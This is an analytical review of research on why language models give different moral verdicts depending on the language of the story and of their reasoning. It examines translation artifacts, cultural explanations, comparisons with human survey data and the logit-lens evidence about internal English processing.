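Li and colleagues ask how much of a model's shift in verdict could have come from the translation, rather than trying to show that the translation is faultless. They vary the input language and the reasoning language separately, which gives four conditions. If a translator made a story harsher in Chinese, it is equally harsh whether the model reasons about it in English or in Chinese. So if the verdict changes with the reasoning language while the story stays the same, something other than the translated story must be responsible.

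The study used 847 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 1,048 dilemmas from a Chinese benchmark, rewritten as first-person stories in the style of the Reddit posts. DeepSeek-R1 translated the Reddit posts into Chinese, and Qwen3 translated the Chinese stories into English. The models had to say whether the writer had acted wrongly. This question is the part of a dilemma that is easiest to mistranslate, but it needed no translation because its wording was the same in all four conditions.

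Thirteen models took part, all from 2025, and nine of them completed all four conditions. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini would not reason in Chinese when told to, and two others don't produce separate reasoning. The results for Ernie 4.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, on the Reddit posts show how the method works. The figures are the percentage of stories in which it found the writer at fault:

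| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 54.9% | 33.7% |
| Story in Chinese | 57.4% | 30.9% |

Write $Y(s, r)$ for this percentage when the story is in language $s$ and the reasoning in language $r$. Each effect is the average size of two shifts, ignoring their direction:

$$\Delta_{\text{input}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|Y(\text{zh},\text{en}) - Y(\text{en},\text{en})\big| + \big|Y(\text{zh},\text{zh}) - Y(\text{en},\text{zh})\big|\Big),$$

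$$\Delta_{\text{reasoning}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|Y(\text{en},\text{zh}) - Y(\text{en},\text{en})\big| + \big|Y(\text{zh},\text{zh}) - Y(\text{zh},\text{en})\big|\Big).$$

For Ernie, changing the story's language shifts the rate by 2.5 and 2.8 points, while changing the reasoning language shifts it by 21.2 and 26.5 points. Poor translation can't explain the 21.2-point drop in the top row, because both conditions use the original English posts.

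Ernie is an extreme case. Claude Sonnet 4 moved by less than 3 points either way on the Reddit posts. Across the nine models, the reasoning language had about twice the effect of the input language on the overall rate, but not on the number of individual verdicts that changed:

| Average over nine models | Reddit stories | Chinese stories |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in rate, input language | 3.46 points | 3.34 points |
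| Shift in rate, reasoning language | 7.16 points | 6.88 points |
| Flip rate, input language | 18.3% | 16.1% |
| Flip rate, reasoning language | 17.8% | 13.1% |

The factor of two is less certain than it looks. Applying Li and colleagues' formula to the rates they list for each model gives 7.2 points for input language and 11.3 for reasoning language on the Reddit stories, and 2.0 and 6.2 on the Chinese ones. At least one row of the Reddit figures seems to be wrong. With English stories, Grok 4's rate shifts by 19 points when the reasoning language changes, but only 12% of its verdicts flip, and the net shift can't be larger than the flip rate. Reasoning language has the larger effect whichever figures are right.

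The original Chinese stories provide the cleanest evidence, since they involve no translation and their listed rates contain no such contradiction. Eight of the nine models found the writer at fault less often when told to reason in Chinese than in English. The ninth, Nemotron, found the writer at fault 12 points more often in Chinese.

### Flips that cancel

The last two rows of the table show that changing the language of the story flips at least as many verdicts as changing the reasoning language does. For each model, Li and colleagues divide the flip rate from changing the reasoning language by the flip rate from changing the story's language. The ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2 for every model on the Reddit stories. On the Chinese stories it falls to between 0.56 and 0.73 for Claude, GPT-OSS, Grok and GLM, so for these models changing the story's language flips clearly more verdicts.

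The two kinds of flip differ in how evenly they split between directions. A model with the average flip rate (18.3%) and average net shift (3.46 points) on the Reddit stories would flip about 10.9% of verdicts one way and 7.4% the other, so most of the flips cancel. For reasoning language, the corresponding figures are 12.5% and 5.3%. In a separate count of 2,518 verdicts that flipped when only the reasoning language changed, 68% were "at fault" with English reasoning and "not at fault" with Chinese reasoning.

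Chinese versions of the stories make some models harsher and others more lenient, so the input-language shifts also cancel out across models. In a regression that combined their verdicts, the story's language had no significant effect on how often the models found fault. Reasoning in Chinese made them significantly more lenient on both sets.

The study therefore rules out translation as the cause of most of the overall lean towards leniency, but not as the cause of individual flips. Artifacts might well produce the pattern that Li and colleagues found for input language, because one careless verb can make a writer look worse while another makes a different writer look better, leaving the overall rate almost unchanged. Li and colleagues acknowledge that translation, or their own rewriting of the stories, could explain the sensitivity to input language on the Chinese set.

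Sensitivity to wording alone could explain these flips. The 18.3% flip rate for input language is between the rates van Nuenen and Sachdeva found in English when they made small edits to similar posts and when they retold them from another point of view. To find out how much of that 18.3% is specific to the change of language, researchers could give a model two Chinese translations of each post and count how often its verdicts differ.

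### A second translator

Li and colleagues also had Google Translate, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 translate the Reddit posts into Chinese, though they compared overall rates instead of individual verdicts. The new translations' embedding similarity to DeepSeek's averaged between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then repeated all four conditions with Google's translation on the eight models they could still run. Changing the reasoning language moved the rate by 7.79 points on average, and changing the input language moved it by 3.35, a ratio of 2.33.

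Three models account for that ratio:

| Google Translate version | Input language | Reasoning language |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie | 6.71 points | 27.88 points |
| DeepSeek | 2.78 points | 10.41 points |
| Nemotron | 0.80 points | 7.69 points |
| Average of the other five models | 3.30 points | 3.27 points |

For Claude, GLM, GPT-OSS, Grok and Qwen, the two languages mattered about equally. The replication shows that DeepSeek's translations didn't create the large reasoning-language effects in the first three models, but it doesn't support a general rule that reasoning language matters twice as much.

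The replication also bears on the ordinary comparison, in which story and reasoning are both in English or both in Chinese. Models found fault 5.6 points less often in Chinese with DeepSeek's translations and 2.6 points less often with Google's. Li and colleagues treat the two results as close, and the difference between them isn't statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from just below zero to 7.4 points, so DeepSeek's choices may have produced a good part of the original drop. This is plausible because DeepSeek was told to write natural, colloquial Chinese, with cultural adaptation where appropriate. YouTube became the Chinese app Xiaohongshu in one post, and a text message became a WeChat link.

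Two of the other arguments that Li and colleagues offer against translation artifacts are weak. The first is that translation changed the stories' moral content by only about 0.02 standard deviations on average, compared with effects above 1.6. But the 1.6 measures how much more lenient models are than people, not an effect of language, and the 0.02 is an average in which changes in opposite directions cancel, as the flips do. The second is that the Chinese stories had the better translations but showed larger effects. Li and colleagues' own averages show slightly smaller language effects for those stories.

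### The same priorities, applied more leniently

Li and colleagues had five models rate each story on moral considerations such as harm, loyalty and authority, to see what changes along with the verdicts. They fitted a regression that predicts a model's verdicts from these ratings. The size and sign of each coefficient show how strongly and in which direction a consideration affects the verdict, and the intercept measures how harsh the model is before any consideration applies.

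The order of the coefficients stayed fairly stable across languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The intercept moved much more, mainly when the reasoning language changed. Ernie's went from 0.22 with everything in English to −0.94 with everything in Chinese. Li and colleagues conclude that models keep their moral priorities but apply them more leniently, which developers could probably correct more easily than a change of values.

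A correlation of 0.88 is less strict than it sounds when there are only seven considerations to rank, because three adjacent pairs could swap places and the correlation would still be 0.89. The ratings are also rough, since the five models agreed reasonably well about harm but much less about purity.

Individual cases can also seem to show a real change of values. In one Reddit post, a couple take in the writer's sister and her husband, who have lost their apartment because of their child's medical debts, and ask them to stop showering together. When everything was in English, the verdict was that the hosts had imposed a needless rule on guests under great stress. When everything was in Chinese, it was that homeowners may set basic rules and that shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese family culture. The case isn't typical, because Li and colleagues chose it for its large shift.

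### What else the instruction changes

Ruling out the translated story as the cause of a changed verdict doesn't show that the language of the reasoning is the cause. To make each model reason in Chinese, Li and colleagues told it that it was a native Chinese speaker who thinks only in Chinese. This prompt might lead a model to play a Chinese person and give the verdict it associates with one.

Ernie's behavior suggests that the instruction to reason in a particular language itself affects verdicts. When told to reason in English about a Chinese story, Ernie often did not comply, and on the Chinese set it apparently never did. Yet it found fault in 43.6% of those stories when told to reason in English, compared with 31.5% when told to reason in Chinese. If the reasoning was in Chinese both times, the difference must come from the instruction or from the language of the short explanation that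 accompanies each verdict. Among the six models that nearly always complied, the average shifts were 5.2 points for reasoning language and 3.5 for input language, so the gap between the two is narrower but remains.

A small experiment tried to remove the role-play. Li and colleagues asked three models to answer in Chinese but apply exactly the moral principles they would use in English:

| | Verdicts that differ from English, native-speaker instruction | Verdicts that differ from English, same-principles instruction |
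|---|---|---|
| Ernie | 50.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen | 28.6% | 25.0% |
| Claude | 11.5% | 7.7% |

Most of the flips remained, which suggests that role-play doesn't fully explain them. But there were only 30 stories, and the drops for Qwen and Claude were only about one verdict each.

The length of the reasoning is another possible cause. The Chinese reasoning had about a quarter as many characters as the English, and shorter reasoning tended to go with more lenient verdicts. Some of the difference in length comes from the writing system, since a faithful Chinese translation of an English passage often has about a third as many characters. The models may therefore have reasoned slightly less in Chinese, but probably not as much less as the character counts suggest. Li and colleagues suggest comparing verdicts whose reasoning is of similar length, which would show how much length matters.

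A model's reasoning could also introduce a translation artifact, even when the story stays fixed. The question asks whether the writer is "the asshole", which it explains as having acted wrongly. A model reasoning in Chinese has to choose its own Chinese term for "asshole". If that term is harsher than the English one, fewer writers will seem to deserve it, and verdicts will become more lenient on every story. Asking only whether the writer acted wrongly, in several wordings, would help detect this.

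Because the study covers only English and Chinese, it can't show whether models become lenient when reasoning in Chinese specifically or in any language other than English. This also leaves open the comparison Li and colleagues draw with bilingual people.

### Adapting dilemmas instead of translating them

Lee and colleagues object to direct translation for a different reason. A story set at Thanksgiving or in a Wendy's is still American even when translated well into Hindi. For their benchmark, MCLASH, they instead adapt each story to places where people speak the target language. In the Korean version, for example, Amazon might become Naver or Kakao.

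The researchers started with 345 long English dilemmas and had the model Qwen3-32B adapt them into Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish. Native speakers revised the adaptations using a checklist that covered food, institutions, gestures, idioms and units of measurement. The researchers then translated the stories back into English to find names that were still American. They report no measure of agreement between the native speakers, because several replacements for the same company can be equally good.

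Adaptation makes the dilemmas more natural by changing their facts to suit the audience, but this makes the answers harder to compare. One example in the guidelines replaces racism between Black and white people with discrimination against ethnic minorities. If a model then gives different answers, the cause could be the language, the change of minority or the history behind the story. Direct translation keeps the facts the same, but they may be more familiar to speakers of one language than another.

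The sets also differ in size, because Lee and colleagues dropped stories that made no sense in a culture or that the model had adapted badly:

| English | Malay | Spanish | Korean | Hindi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 345 | 330 | 319 | 317 | 277 | 264 |

An average over the 264 Chinese stories isn't directly comparable with one over the 345 English stories, because the stories missing from the Chinese set are presumably the ones most tied to American life. Comparing only the stories kept in all six languages would fix this part of the problem. That leaves at least 127 stories, since the five adapted sets left out 218 in total, counting repeats.

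MCLASH also differs in its task, which is to judge an action as a described character would. In one story, a fire chief lets his crew take wood from trees they have cut down, and the model is asked whether punishing him is acceptable. The character whose view it must take cares about ethics in public service but also believes in forgiving honest mistakes, so the correct answer is "ambiguous". A wrong answer shows that the model has misjudged the character's priorities, but not what its own verdict would be.

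The benchmark's main purpose is to test a prompting method called MET. The model chooses from a list of 37 moral theories and ways of reasoning, such as deontology or weighing harms against benefits, then reasons with its choices in the language of the story. Prompting alone made almost no difference to Qwen3-4B, a small model, and the results for two other small models were mixed. Lee and colleagues also trained each model on whichever of its own reasoning texts had led to correct answers, a version they call MET-D. This raised scores by an average of 3.7 points out of 100 across the three models.

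Lee and colleagues also measured which theories helped most in each language. Contractarianism, which judges an act by whether everyone affected could agree to it, helped considerably in Korean and Chinese, and they connect this with Confucian ideas of mutual obligation. But the Korean stories were adapted and differ from the English ones, so the theory may just suit the adapted stories.

One comparison by Lee and colleagues avoids this problem by keeping the stories fixed and changing only the reasoning language, as Li and colleagues did. By default, Qwen3-4B mostly reasoned in a language other than the story's when the story was in Hindi, Korean, Malay or Spanish. When Lee and colleagues started its reasoning with a word in the story's language, it usually continued in that language, and its average score across the five languages other than English fell from 58.6 to 56.4. Its score fell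 from 52.3 to 45.7 in Hindi but rose slightly in Malay and Chinese. Since these questions have correct answers, the drop in Hindi reflects more mistakes rather than different values. Some verdicts may therefore change with the reasoning language because the model reasons less well in that language, at least when the model is this small.

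## Whether models answer as the speakers of each language do

The cultural explanation for differences between languages is that a model picks up the moral views of the people who write in each language. Researchers can test this by checking whether its verdicts in Hindi move towards those of Hindi speakers.

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, call it intuitive that models would answer as the speakers of each language do, but list several reasons they might not. Developers select which text to include, some text in any language is translated, and some societies have put far more of their writing online than others. Models also apply much of what they learn in English to languages with little training text.

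The argument does seem to work for politics. Osmonbekov (2026) describes a study in *Nature* which found that Chinese state-controlled media gets into training data and can influence how models answer questions about China. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. But the Chinese government publishes a great deal of text that takes one side on that subject, and nobody does the same for the footbridge dilemma.

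### What would count as a match

Let $h_\ell$ be the percentage of speakers of language $\ell$ who accept some act, and $m_\ell$ the percentage of the time that a model accepts it in that language. The two might be related like this:

$$m_\ell = \alpha + \beta h_\ell + e_\ell.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a constant and $\beta$ measures how closely the model follows the speakers. If $\beta$ is 1, a 10-point difference between two groups of speakers appears as a 10-point difference in the model's answers. If $\beta$ is 0, the model's answers do not vary with the speakers' views. The last term, $e_\ell$, covers everything else that varies with language, including translation artifacts and mistakes.

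A model can have a $\beta$ of 0 and still give very different verdicts in different languages, so a difference alone doesn't support the cultural explanation. Even a difference in the right direction is weak evidence when a study has only two languages and one question, because chance would produce it half the time. MultiTP compares models with human preferences, but its misalignment score doesn't measure direction.

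If the cultural explanation is right, a model should also match Hindi speakers better when it answers their dilemmas in Hindi than in English. This simpler check guards against mistaking poor language skills for a cultural difference, since a model might match English speakers well in English and Hindi speakers badly in Hindi just because its Hindi is poor.

Even a perfect model couldn't match its answers to a particular community using only the language of the prompt, because several communities can share a language. In the surveys that Vicario and colleagues use, interviewers used English in 98% of interviews in the United States and 86% in Kenya, and Spanish in every interview in Argentina, Mexico and Peru.

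### How people's verdicts differ between countries

The Moral Machine, the online experiment behind MultiTP's vignettes, provides the largest human comparison. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues sorted countries into three broad clusters by their preferences. People in the eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Taiwan, had a weaker preference for saving the young over the old. People in more individualistic countries more strongly preferred to save the larger group.

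*Universals and Variations in Moral Decisions Made in 42 Countries by 70,000 Participants* (Awad and colleagues, 2020) is the best source on sacrificial dilemmas. In every country, people accepted diverting the trolley at the switch more often than pushing the man off the footbridge. Acceptance of each act varied a good deal between countries and tended to be lower in East Asian ones. Awad and colleagues link this to relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Where relationships are hard to leave, people may be more careful not to look like someone who would sacrifice a friend.

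These participants chose to visit a website, so they don't represent their countries well. But Henrik Ahlenius and Torbjörn Tännsjö found a similar difference in 2012 with about 3,000 randomly selected people in the United States, Russia and China. The Chinese respondents were the least willing to accept the sacrifice.

The cultural explanation therefore predicts that a model will accept the sacrifice less often in Chinese, Japanese or Korean than in English. It makes no special prediction about which of the two dilemmas will have the higher acceptance rate, since that is the same everywhere. The predicted difference between languages doesn't follow from what is known about bilingual people, because in Costa and colleagues' crossed experiment the particular language hardly mattered.

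### Self and group in English and Chinese

The best-known evidence for the cultural explanation comes from psychological tests rather than moral dilemmas. In *Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang gave GPT-4 and Ernie 3.5 a set of these tests in English and Chinese, running each test 100 times in each language, as Dolan (2026) recounts in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*.

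Some tests measured whether the models put the individual or the group first. In one, both models picked pairs of circles to represent a person's relationship with family or colleagues, and they chose circles that overlapped more in Chinese than in English. Other tests measured styles of thinking. In one, the models judged whether it follows that cigarettes are healthy if all things made of plants are healthy and cigarettes are made of plants. They were more likely to accept the logic in English and to reject the absurd conclusion in Chinese.

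These differences match ones that psychologists have reported between Western and East Asian people. They matched across several tests, which is better evidence than a single shift in the right direction. The language also affected advice. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, GPT preferred an insurance slogan about "your family's future" in Chinese and one about "your future" in English.

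Zhang and Lu told Dolan that the effects were medium to large by the standards of behavioral science. But behavioral scientists normally judge the size of a difference against the variation between people, whereas here the variation is between runs of one model on the same few questions. More runs make the estimates for those questions more precise, but they don't show whether other questions would produce the same result.

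In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) object that each of Lu and colleagues' tests had only 4 to 12 questions. Lu and colleagues had not released those questions, so Sun and Wang wrote their own and gave 30 to 60 per experiment to eight newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Ernie 4.5. They found no overall effect of language across four experiments. In a fifth, which used the original circles, only Ernie's answers differed by language.

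Their results do not rule out an effect of language. Eight models in four experiments give 32 comparisons, and they list seven as significant, while chance alone would produce one or two. But no model was affected in all four experiments, and only GPT and Qwen were affected in more than one. That pattern looks more like scattered sensitivity to language than a stable Chinese or English outlook.

One of the four experiments was also a poor test, because Sun and Wang told the models to answer as an average Chinese person in both languages. Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction, given in English, makes a model's answers look much like its Chinese ones, so the instruction could hide the difference Sun and Wang were looking for. Sun and Wang also had the models justify every answer, which may have made them more consistent.

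That instruction can evidently produce "Chinese" answers from an English prompt, so the model must have learned something about how Chinese people are supposed to answer. When the prompt is in Chinese, these tests can't show whether the model is reproducing what Chinese speakers write or treating the language as a clue that the user is Chinese and adjusting to a stereotype.

Other attitudes also change with language. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, researchers described a friend's low mood to ChatGPT-4o. The model recommended a therapist more strongly in English (an average rating of 81) than in Chinese (72). Whether the friend lived in China or the United States made no significant difference. This fits the cultural explanation if English speakers recommend therapy more readily than Chinese speakers. That is plausible, but showing it would require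 a comparison with people.

### Nine languages and the quality of institutions

Powdthavee tested a more specific version of the cultural explanation. Evading tax is plainly wrong where officials are honest and taxes pay for schools, but people may see it as reasonable where officials steal the money. If their writing reflects this view, models should be more lenient about such acts in the languages of countries with weaker institutions. The nine languages ranged from Danish, whose country scored 89 on a 100-point index where higher scores mean less corruption, to Bengali, whose country scored 23.

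In a first study, the stories named the institutional problem directly. The results were null, with language explaining less than 0.2% of the variation in 48,128 ratings. Powdthavee suspected that words such as "bribe" trigger the same trained response in every language, so the second study added versions of the stories that left it unclear whether the institutions were working.

With these ambiguous stories, some differences ran in the predicted direction. Models were stricter in Danish and Japanese than in Hindi and Bengali about acts such as dodging the demands of a predatory state. But there were exceptions:

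- Hindi was usually the most lenient language, although Bengali had the lowest score on the corruption index.
- Thai was fairly lenient when the story was ambiguous and markedly stricter when it named the problem.
- Ratings of nepotism hardly varied between languages in the ambiguous stories.

For all 36 pairs of languages, Powdthavee compared the difference in ratings with the difference in their countries' institutions, measured by three indexes of corruption, rule of law and press freedom. For the ambiguous stories, the correlation was 0.158, which was not significant ($p = 0.206$). Without Chinese, it rose to 0.517 ($p = 0.033$).

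Powdthavee treats the second figure as exploratory, and it deserves caution. Dropping the worst-fitting language will raise almost any correlation, and the usual significance test doesn't account for that choice. The reasons for treating Chinese as special are also only partly convincing. One is that DeepSeek, the only Chinese model of the six, avoids politically sensitive conclusions in Chinese. In the first study, it rated the institutional acts about half a point lower in Chinese than the Western models did. But this would have lowered the six-model average in Chinese by only about 0.08, while the typical spread between languages was 0.19.

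The other reason is a finding by Haslett and colleagues that leading models, including Chinese ones, give answers in Chinese that are closer to the values of Western populations than to those of Chinese people. If that is right, it explains the exception but is evidence against the theory, because Chinese is one of the best-represented languages in training data and its speakers' views should therefore show most clearly.

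The evidence that ambiguity matters is also mixed. Ambiguous stories produced larger differences between languages than control stories about private matters such as deceiving a friend. But the planned comparison, between ambiguous and explicit versions, was not significant ($p = 0.086$). The control and explicit stories also had two translations per language, one natural and one literal, while the ambiguous stories had only a literal one. Averaging two translations reduces the effect of quirks in either, so translation artifacts could have made the ambiguous stories look more variable across languages.

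In a separate test, the link with institutions was stronger for ambiguous stories than for explicit ones ($p = 0.036$). But the published p-value matches a calculation that treats the 36 pairs as independent observations, and because they come from only nine languages, the true uncertainty is larger.

The study's main limitation is that it has no human ratings of the stories. A corruption index measures how institutions work rather than what people think of tax evasion, and people who suffer from corruption may condemn it strongly. In the survey data that Vicario and colleagues use, people in several countries outside the West also say that bribery and cheating on taxes are hardly ever justifiable. A model's answers could therefore follow the corruption index closely and still differ from those of the language's speakers.

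### Verdicts from native speakers

Farid and colleagues compared 13 open models with human verdicts directly. UniMoral, one of their sets of dilemmas, has 194 dilemmas per language, each with the action that most native-speaking judges chose. They measured agreement with a weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines two things for each possible answer: how often the model is right when it gives that answer, and how many of the cases where people gave it the model finds. Agreement was highest in English:

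| UniMoral score | English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 models | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.34 |

If models answered as the speakers of each language do, their average scores in English and Arabic should be about equal. The higher English average suggests that they don't, though three of the 13 models did as well or better in Arabic. The 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 scored 0.24 in Arabic, while the 27-billion-parameter version scored 0.90. The Arab moral views in the two versions' training texts seem unlikely to differ enough to explain this gap, so the smaller model probably failed at the task.

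The scores aren't safe to compare across languages anyway, because they depend on how evenly people's choices divide. Suppose speakers chose the first of two actions in a share $p$ of the dilemmas, and a model chooses the first action every time, without reading. Its weighted F1 score is then

$$\frac{2p^2}{1+p}.$$

| Speakers chose the first action in | 30% of dilemmas | 50% | 83% |
|---|---|---|---|
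| Score for always choosing it | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

The same mindless model could thus score about as well as the English average or as badly as the Hindi one. Farid and colleagues don't report how the choices divide in each language or how often the judges agreed. Agreement also matters because a narrow majority is nearly arbitrary, and no model can predict it reliably.

Some of the lowest scores probably come from answers that the researchers' program couldn't read. Random answers would score about 0.5 on evenly divided choices, yet several models scored 0.13 in Hindi or Arabic. Farid and colleagues report an example from another set of dilemmas in which the Hindi response contained no usable verdict.

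They also found that models' answers in English, Spanish and Russian disagreed on only 9% to 13% of items, which adds to the doubt about whether UniMoral avoids translation. If the items are translations of one another, UniMoral doesn't remove translation as a possible cause. If they are unrelated dilemmas, the answers would agree that often only if the models chose the same option, such as the first action, more than nine times in ten. Their scores would then depend mostly on how often people chose that option.

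The Chinese benchmark CMoralEval allows the simpler check described earlier, because the dilemmas and the Chinese judges' verdicts stay fixed while the language of the prompt changes. The scores listed for each model show average agreement with the Chinese verdicts of 0.52 in English, 0.51 in Russian, 0.47 in Spanish and 0.46 in Chinese. Prompting in Chinese gave no advantage, even though the prompts in the other languages were machine translations. This is only weak evidence against the cultural explanation, because the scores are too close to chance in every language to show much about whose views the models share. Each item asks for a yes or no, so guessing would score about 0.5 if the two answers were equally common.

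### The reasoning and the text behind it

Farid and colleagues also examined how Qwen3.5 27B explained its verdicts. A second model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored each explanation for ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism led in five of the six languages, with between 38% and 56% of the total, and deontology led in Hindi. The cultural explanation would predict that the reasoning varies more between languages, and in particular that it is less utilitarian in Chinese than in English.

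Part of this uniformity may come from the prompts, which asked for the same moral theories in every language. Many of the dilemmas belong to ETHICS, a benchmark organized by moral theory, and the instructions often named the theory to apply. One Hindi prompt told the model that it was an expert in utilitarian ethics. The Hindi exception might reflect Indian ideas of duty, as Farid and colleagues suggest, but the model's Hindi explanations were also shorter and its verdicts often poor.

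The researchers then tested whether speakers' values predicted models' choices. The people who judged the UniMoral dilemmas had also completed a questionnaire about how much they cared about moral concerns such as harm, fairness and authority. If models' choices in Arabic reflect Arabic speakers' values, those speakers' scores might help predict them. The scores did not predict models' choices in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. Fairness scores predicted choices in English and Spanish, but in opposite directions, and harm scores did not predict choices in any language.

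This is weaker evidence than it seems. With 194 dilemmas per language, the analysis could miss a modest link. And if the order of the two actions is arbitrary, caring about harm wouldn't make anyone more likely to choose the first one. The natural benchmark would be how well the same scores predict people's own choices.

Farid and colleagues also searched the training data of one model, OLMo 2, for phrases from its answers. Its developers have published that data, and a tool called OLMoTrace finds word-for-word matches in it. Only about 3% of the words in the English answers matched, and the share was similarly low in other languages. Most matches came from the step-by-step reasoning, and only about 1% from the verdicts. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model draws general patterns from its training data rather than copying moral judgments.

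The first step of the cultural argument, that text in a language comes largely from its speakers, is probably right. A search for text matching the English, Chinese, Hindi and Russian answers found documents mainly from the corresponding parts of the world. Most of the matching documents were also in the language of the answer, but that is expected because the tool searches for identical words. The search settings limited how much matching text the tool could return.

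Farid and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that the text shaped the verdicts. The most frequent sources for the Chinese answers included commentary on video games and an article about a restaurant's design. Those for the Russian answers included advice on studying for exams. A model can pick up phrasing from such pages, but it is unlikely to pick up a view about sacrificing one person to save five.

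### Comparing models with surveys of moral attitudes

Vicario and colleagues made the broadest comparison with human answers, though it covers attitudes rather than dilemmas. They used the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, which ask people to rate how justifiable various acts are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They asked GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, 13 of these questions ten times in each survey language. They then combined the model's answers into a score for each country, weighted by the languages its respondents had used.

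The model's answers varied considerably with language, but agreed best with those of people in English-speaking and Western European countries. The pattern depended on the subject:

| Subject | Examples | How the model's answers compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Civic rules | Cheating on taxes, taking bribes | Stricter almost everywhere, with little variation |
| Personal and medical choices | Abortion, divorce, euthanasia | Close to Western views in all languages |
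| Social order | Suicide, prostitution, the death penalty | More accepting than people outside the West |
| Political violence | A single question | More accepting, and more varied than people's views |

In the earlier formula, $\beta$ is well below 1 for civic rules and personal choices, because real differences between countries mostly disappear in the models' answers. On political violence, the models' answers differ widely between languages even though people in most countries reject it, so these differences have little to do with the speakers and belong in $e_\ell$.

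Vicario and colleagues contradict themselves about which way the model errs on personal choices. They write that it is more restrictive than people outside the West, but also that it moves towards Western views, which are more accepting. The second statement fits the rest of their analysis better.

Their method also produces some of the uniformity. Because the model has one set of answers per language, Argentina and Mexico get identical scores whatever their people think, and Kenya's score is close to Britain's. This would shrink the distances between Western and other countries even if the model perfectly matched the average speaker of each language. But sharing answers between countries can't explain why the model's answers about abortion and divorce cluster around Western views in languages that few Westerners speak.

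Other questionnaire studies found similar results. In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) gave four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, a questionnaire about moral values in eight languages. According to Farid and colleagues' summary, the models' profiles depended on the language. Vicario and colleagues cite the study among those that found models agreed inconsistently with speakers of less well-represented languages. In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2023), Katharina Hämmerl and colleagues found that the moral biases of an earlier generation of models also differed between languages, but the differences didn't necessarily correspond to those between people.

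### Attitudes and verdicts

Models' attitudes and styles of thinking may follow language more than their verdicts on dilemmas do, which would help reconcile these results, but two findings count against this. The clearest matches with speakers come from tasks using overlapping circles, slogans and logic puzzles, while there is no convincing match with native speakers' verdicts on dilemmas. But Vicario and colleagues also asked about attitudes, and the models' answers mostly did not follow the speakers'. Sun and Wang also found little trace of the differences in thinking style in newer models.

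Whether a model's answers vary by language may depend more on whether developers trained it to take a position on the question. Developers have good reason to reward consistent answers about bribery and killing, but little reason to do so for questions about how much two circles overlap. This would explain why GPT-4o mini condemns tax cheating in every language when a survey question explicitly mentions it, while the models in Powdthavee's study varied more when a story only implied wrongdoing. This explanation is a guess, because none of these studies compared a model's answers before and after that training.

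The cultural explanation is plausible for some attitudes and political subjects but poorly supported for moral dilemmas. Many of the differences between languages don't match differences between speakers, and some of the largest, in Hindi and Arabic, look more like failures to do the task. But the evidence isn't strong enough to reject the explanation, because none of these studies compared a model's verdicts on the switch and footbridge dilemmas in each language with the figures from the 42 countries, which would be the most direct test.

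## Whether models have a foreign-language effect of their own

A model learns all its languages from text, mostly in the same training run, so the age and setting of learning don't make any of them foreign. To test for an effect like the human one, researchers first need another way to decide which languages are foreign to a model.

### What "foreign" could mean

A language could be called foreign to a model if little of the model's training text was in that language. By that standard, almost every language except English was foreign to Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023. Its training text was 89.7% English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese, according to *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024). The Chinese share still came to 2.6 billion tokens, more than most people read in a lifetime.

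A language could also be foreign to a model in the sense that the model performs worse in it, which is closer to what proficiency means in people, or in the sense that the model processes it internally through another language, much as a beginner translates in their head.

These definitions can conflict for the same model. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) gave models school mathematics problems in 11 languages and controlled which language they reasoned in. One was a version of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, that a Japanese company had adapted for Japanese. It solved 80% of the problems when it reasoned in English, 74% in Chinese and 47% in Japanese. Two standard Qwen models did at least as well in Chinese as in English, and LLM-jp, a model developed in Japan, did best in Japanese. Knowing who built a model, or for whom, is therefore not enough to identify its strongest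 language.

### Whether models work in English internally

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and the model converts the last hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens is a method that applies this final conversion early. If $h_j$ is the hidden state after layer $j$ and $W$ is the matrix used in the conversion, then, apart from a rescaling step,

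$$p_j = \operatorname{softmax}(W h_j),$$

where softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The result shows which word the model would favor if it stopped at layer $j$.

Wendler and colleagues used this method on Llama 2. In one test, they showed it four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by *fleur* ("flower"), which it had to translate into Chinese. The early layers gave no sensible word. In later layers, the most likely word was the English "flower", although the prompt contained no English, and the Chinese word became more likely only near the end. They suggest that the model's middle layers represent concepts in a form that is closer to English than to other languages, but they don't conclude that it first translates everything into English.

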